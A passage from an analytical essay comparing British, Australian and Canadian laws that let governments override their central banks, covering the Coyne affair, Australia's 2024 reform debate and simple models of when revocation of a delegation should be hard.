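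Britain's reserve power is in section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 (UK Parliament, *Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998). Australia's is in section 11 of its Reserve Bank Act (AustLII, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*), and Canada's is in section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 1985).

| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | A disagreement about what is best for the people of Australia | A disagreement about monetary policy |
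| Before the order | The Treasury consults the governor | The treasurer and the bank's board try to agree, and the board then states its case in writing | The finance minister consults the governor |
| Who decides | The Treasury | The governor-general, on ministers' advice | The finance minister, with the cabinet's approval |
| Publicity | The order goes to Parliament | The order and both sides' statements go to Parliament within 15 sitting days | The government publishes the order at once and puts it before Parliament |
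| Vote in Parliament | Both houses must approve within 28 days, or the order lapses | None | None |
| Time limit | Three months | None | A period stated in the order |

The British power combines several of the remedies. Parliament fixed the grounds in advance, which makes a justified order easier to defend because ministers can point to a rule that predates the dispute. The order expires automatically. While it is in force, the bank's usual legal objectives do not apply, so its officials don't have to choose between two duties.

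These conditions also have gaps. The Treasury itself decides whether the circumstances are extreme. Long parliamentary recesses don't count towards the 28 days, so an order made at the start of the summer break could run for most of its three months without a vote. Section 19 does not expressly prevent the Treasury from making a new order when the old one expires, though ministers would have to defend it again. A bank could also do considerable damage in circumstances that are not extreme.

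### Canada after the Coyne affair

Canada's power grew out of a dispute in which the government had no such procedure. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, criticised John Diefenbaker's government in speeches, and ministers complained that Coyne's monetary policy was too restrictive. As Kronick and colleagues recount, the government introduced a bill in 1961 to declare the governor's post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate, dominated by the opposition Liberals, rejected it. Coyne then resigned.

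Louis Rasminsky, who succeeded James Coyne as governor of the Bank of Canada, would take the job only if the government made clear who had the final say. Rasminsky (1961) wrote that the bank should be able to withstand day-to-day pressure, but that in a serious and persistent conflict the government should be able to give it formal instructions. The government would then be directly responsible for the policy, and a governor who could not carry it out in good conscience should resign. Parliament wrote this power to instruct the bank into law in 1967.

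A directive is formally a partial revocation, because it must be specific, last for a stated period and leave the governor in charge of everything else. But officials have understood that a governor who received one would resign immediately, and the government would then need a new governor in the middle of a public quarrel. This discourages ministers from issuing a directive over a minor disagreement, but it also makes a justified one harder to issue. Kronick and colleagues regard the need for a public directive as a sign of the bank's independence, but they think a government could abuse the power, and they want Parliament to have more oversight of its use.

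### Australia's attempt to give up its override

An independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, recommended in 2023 that the government give up its power to overrule the bank's decisions. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, introduced a bill to do so that November. According to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* (2024), no government had ever used the power. The reviewers thought that keeping it put the bank's independence at risk, and noted that countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy had suffered higher inflation. British and Canadian central banking laws include such a power, although Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* records the reviewers' evidence that the laws of comparable countries do not.

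Several former economic policymakers opposed the repeal of section 11. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, thought the section could settle the kind of conflict that arises once or twice a century. In evidence quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, he argued that the procedure was too politically demanding for a government to use over a monthly interest rate decision, and that without it a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. Peter Costello, a former treasurer, warned that the new law might not have the old one's restrictions.

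That report came from senators who wanted to keep section 11 and had reason to choose evidence that helped their case. But according to the Parliament of Australia's *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report*, another former governor, Bernie Fraser, also warned that disputes would have to be settled by an improvised process. The Coyne affair is a good example of this. Kronick and colleagues mention a more recent one in the United States, where President Trump has tried to fire the chair and other members of the Federal Reserve's board. American law gives him no comparable power to order a change in interest rates, though he might have tried to remove the board members even if it did.

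Macfarlane said the power was "definitely on people's minds" at the top of the bank, while the current governor, Michele Bullock, did not believe it affected how the board operated. Both could be right if officials knew about the power but never expected a government to use it over an ordinary decision. In that case, the prospect of a government using section 11 had little influence on their decisions, which is what a government should want from a power it keeps for emergencies.

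In an August 2024 interview published by the Australian Treasury (2024), Chalmers offered a compromise that would have let him overrule the bank only in emergencies. The next month the Greens, a smaller party whose votes could pass the bill, asked for an interest rate cut in return for their support. Their senator Nick McKim did not care whether Chalmers forced the cut or the bank chose to make it, according to InDaily's *Labor rejects demand to force RBA interest rate cut* (2024). The government refused. But the Greens could make this demand only because Chalmers could overrule the bank, so the power exposed him to pressure even though he did not want to use it.

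In November the Greens agreed to pass the bill without the repeal, as InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports. Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) removed only the first subsection of section 11, on keeping the government informed, and put similar duties in a new section. The Act kept the override and did not add the emergency limit that Chalmers had suggested.

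Two years later, campaigners asked the government to use this power. On 3 November 2026 the Reserve Bank raised its main interest rate for the fifth time that year, to 4.85%, the highest since 2008. Six members of its monetary policy board voted for the rise and three preferred no change, according to The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise*. Unemployment rose to 4.9% in October, a level the bank had not expected until the end of 2027. The Australia Institute, the think tank behind The Point, argued that higher rates could not bring down fuel prices and might cause a recession.

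The Australia Institute may be right about interest rates, but a disagreement that also divides the bank's own board is a poor reason for an emergency override. The institute's historical example is much stronger. According to its *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, the central bank refused in 1930 to fund the government's plan to soften the Great Depression, and the government backed down. Under the British test, ministers could probably have called the circumstances of 1930 extreme, but would have found it much harder to say the same of November 2026. Section 11 does not distinguish between these cases. The institute's petition also asks Parliament to overrule the bank, but under section 11 the government decides and Parliament only receives the documents.

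### What publicity deters

A good override procedure does a government more harm when the government has bad reasons for using it. Suppose that forcing a rate cut would benefit a government by 40 units before an election and by 50 in a depression. If using the procedure always did the government 30 units of harm, it would deter neither cut, and if it always did 60, it would deter both. But if the government has to publish the central bank's objections beside its own case, the harm might be 60 before the election, when the objections are convincing, and 10 in the depression, when they are not. The government would then overrule the bank only in the depression.

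This depends on voters punishing a government that gives bad reasons. Cheaper mortgages are popular, and a government might gain votes by publishing its case for them. Investors may then be a better deterrent. If they expect an interest rate cut to cause inflation, they will want higher interest on the government's debt, and banks may have to charge more for long-term mortgages.

Publicity also does little to limit quieter influence. A government can appoint people who share its views to the committee that sets interest rates. In Britain, the Chancellor (the finance minister) chose four of the nine members under the arrangements the Bank of England described in 1998. Appointments take longer to change policy than an order does, but ministers don't have to publish the bank's objections to them. A treasurer can also threaten in private to use the override. A governor can respond by asking for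 a formal order, so the threat is believable only if the treasurer would accept the resulting publicity.

### When easy revocation does harm

Some delegations are valuable because the principal cannot easily end them. A government's power to override its central bank, for example, can do damage before anyone uses it. Suppose workers expect inflation of 2% and ask for pay rises to match. If they start to believe that the government will force a rate cut before the next election and push inflation up to 5%, they will ask for 5% now. The bank then has to accept higher inflation or raise interest rates enough to put people out of work.

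Kronick and colleagues trace the case for independent central banks to the 1970s, when inflation in many developed countries rose above 10% and governments often pressed their central banks to keep interest rates low. In a sample of 18 countries between 1970 and 1999, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Independence may not have been the cause, because voters who particularly dislike inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation. A government override does not necessarily ruin a bank's independence. Canada's central bank is subject to one, but it ranks closer to the top on one measure of how central banks behave in practice than on measures of their legal position.

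A principal who makes a promise hard to break may later have a good reason to break it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) analyse this problem in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* for governments that promise to follow an exchange rate rule. The stronger the commitment, the more a government loses by departing from the rule, and they consider this loss a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

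Distrusting oneself can be sensible, though Costello thought it a poor principle for Parliament to act on. He told the Australian inquiry that Parliament would give up section 11 only if it didn't trust itself. SED, however, signed a power of attorney because she expected to make bad decisions about money during hypomanic phases, and a parliament may similarly expect to want low interest rates before elections. A court could release SED from the arrangement when it stopped working, whereas Parliament has no such court but can release itself by passing a new law. Repealing section 11 would therefore have left Australia with an override, but a slower and less predictable one.

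The case for making revocation difficult is strongest when other people have to plan on the delegation lasting. Workers and lenders make agreements for years ahead relying on a central bank's promise, but nobody made plans that depended on Polish job centres being unable to stop using their profiling software. People may still need notice before an agency withdraws a system they use, which justifies an orderly transition but not keeping a harmful system.

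How hard revocation should be also depends on whether the principal or the delegate is likely to do more damage. Suppose that over fifty years a government with an easy override would misuse it five times, doing 10 units of damage each time, but would prevent one disaster that would have done 80. Total damage would be 50 with the easy override and 80 with none. A demanding procedure might allow one misuse and stop the disaster only after it had done 20 units of damage, for a total of 30. If the disaster would do only 25 units of damage and the other figures stayed the same, having no override would be best.

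Dependence can also stop a principal from revoking on impulse, since a high F makes any revocation hard on the principal. But it is a bad way to make a commitment, because revoking is just as hard when the reasons for it are good. A demanding procedure can be easier on a government with a strong case, provided that the government could manage without the bank's advice. Section 11 would be little use to an Australian treasurer if the only economists who could work out what interest rate to order were at the Reserve Bank.
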